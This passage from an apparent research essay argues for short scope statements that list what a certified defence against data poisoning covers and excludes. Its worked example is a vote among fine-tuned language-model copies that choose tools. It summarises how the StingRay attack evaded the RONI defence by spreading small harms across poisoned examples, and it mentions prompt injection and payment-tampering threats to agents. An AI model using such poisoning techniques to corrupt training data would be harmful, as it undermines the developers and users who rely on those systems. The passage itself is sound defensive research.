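A half-page scope statement for Ghitu and Wicker's certificate could combine the useful parts of these formats. It would list each assumption separately, as Sosnin and colleagues do, and distinguish unanswered questions from attacks that the certificate excludes.

> This certificate covers only a vote among 500 fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on which of 150 tools to call. For at least half of the test requests, an attacker who makes up to 248 insertions or deletions in the 50,000 fine-tuning examples cannot make the vote choose a different valid tool. Editing an example counts as two changes. The certificate assumes that each fine-tuning example affects only one copy, that retraining on the same part of the data produces the same copy, that the base model, training settings and request stay the same, and that all 500 copies vote.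 It excludes poison in the base model's training data; changes to the weights, code or vote count; malicious instructions in a request or in anything the agent reads; changes to the details of a call, such as the amount of a payment; and attacks that only stop the agent from making a valid call. It also excludes ordinary errors, and the vote chose the wrong tool in 33% of tests. It is unknown whether the median radius of 248 changes is correct, because the published formula can overstate it. Also unknown are how the researchers assigned examples to the 500 parts, the radii for particular kinds of request, such as payments, and how many fine-tuning examples a real attacker could change.

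Some of these entries require a decision that the paper leaves open. The theorem in Ghitu and Wicker's main text covers any number of changes below the radius, but the version in their appendix also covers a number equal to it. The statement uses 248 rather than 249 to match their definition of the radius.

The statement also excludes attacks that disable the agent by making it produce nonsense rather than a different valid call. Such attacks do not violate the certificate, and the paper's impact statement does not mention them.

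The researchers can fill in the first three entries and some of the fourth. Only the developer who uses the method can estimate how many examples an attacker could change, because that depends on who supplied the examples. A developer who fine-tunes on its own data also has to replace the figures for the radius and the error rate.

### Objections to scope statements

No list of exclusions can be complete, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their cards are not exhaustive. A reader might assume that a certificate covers any attack missing from the list. The sentence "The certificate covers nothing else" is meant to prevent that misreading. The theorem defines exactly which changes are covered, so the exclusions are only examples, and omitting one doesn't enlarge the guarantee.

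This reply does not work for assumptions. If the statement omits one, its entry for what the certificate covers may be false. Suppose the statement above left out the assumption that each example affects only one copy, and a developer scaled all the data with shared constants. One poisoned example could affect all 500 votes, even though the developer had met every listed condition. The best protection is to go through the proof and write down the assumptions each step requires. That is practical for counting votes but much harder for a method that models an entire training run.

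Another objection is that scope statements will turn into boilerplate. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people list minor problems and leave out serious ones to make a safety case look robust. They also found that several published defeaters were so vague that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." Privacy labels for phone apps are a discouraging precedent. Dibia and colleagues cite studies that found Apple's labels hard to locate and sometimes misleading.

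A reviewer can spot boilerplate by asking whether an entry would be equally true of any other certificate, as "This method does not stop all attacks" would be. An entry such as "All 500 copies share one base model, and the certificate does not cover its training data" is more specific, and the developer can also use it to decide what to investigate. Somebody still has to do this reviewing, and the practitioners in the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues worried about who would check the quality of registry entries.

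The most serious objection is that a list of exclusions helps attackers. Suciu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used the assumptions behind existing poisoning defences to design an attack called StingRay. One of the defences, RONI, rejects training examples that noticeably reduce a model's performance, so it assumes that each poisoned example does visible damage by itself. StingRay's examples each do little damage but together make the model misclassify a chosen target. The attack got past RONI and two other defences.

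The defences' designers had left many of these assumptions implicit, but Suciu and colleagues worked them out anyway. The omission therefore did not protect the defences, and it may have kept users from noticing the weakness. A published list would have saved the attackers some work, but a capable attacker can usually reconstruct the list from the paper. Publishing the threat model also doesn't weaken the proof, because the proof doesn't rely on secrecy.

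Disclosing what a certificate leaves out is riskier when it reveals facts about a particular system. It is general knowledge that a fine-tuning certificate does not cover the base model, but naming an outside supplier who provided 4,000 examples would give an attacker a target. A developer can publish the general exclusions and put the system-specific facts in a confidential safety case, where a reviewer can still read them.

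### Evidence on how readers respond

There is little direct evidence that disclosure changes how people judge a guarantee. In the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, 16 differential privacy practitioners explored the prototype registry. It consistently helped them find details and ask new questions about past deployments, but it did not always change their overall view of the technology. When they had to plan a deployment of their own, they based their choices on similar deployments in the registry, though they disagreed about what counted as similar. These results suggest that a scope statement could help specialists ask better questions. The study was small and exploratory, and it did not follow the participants into their real work.

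Dibia and colleagues describe a data release in which a confusing statement about the privacy unit led researchers to think that the guarantee was weaker than its authors claimed, and they had to clarify it. The equivalent mistake with a poisoning certificate would be to confuse a budget of examples with a budget of contributors. Dibia and colleagues also interviewed 12 experts, who largely agreed that organisations should disclose ε and the privacy unit. The experts agreed less about what values are normal for some of the settings, so a reader who has all the numbers may still not know whether the protection is strong.

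Studies of the general public give mixed results. Dibia and colleagues cite work by Franzen and colleagues, who found that numerical descriptions of risk can improve understanding but that people with weak number skills often struggle with them. Cummings and colleagues found written descriptions of differential privacy ineffective. Karegar and colleagues found that metaphors, such as a blurred image, help people understand differential privacy but can mislead them.

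None of these studies tested a list of exclusions, and none involved poisoning. A direct test would be fairly simple, because the theorem determines the right answers. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same certificate, include the scope statement for only one group, and ask both whether the certificate covers a poisoned base model, 200 edited examples or a changed payment amount. For the tool-calling certificate, the correct answer to all three is no.
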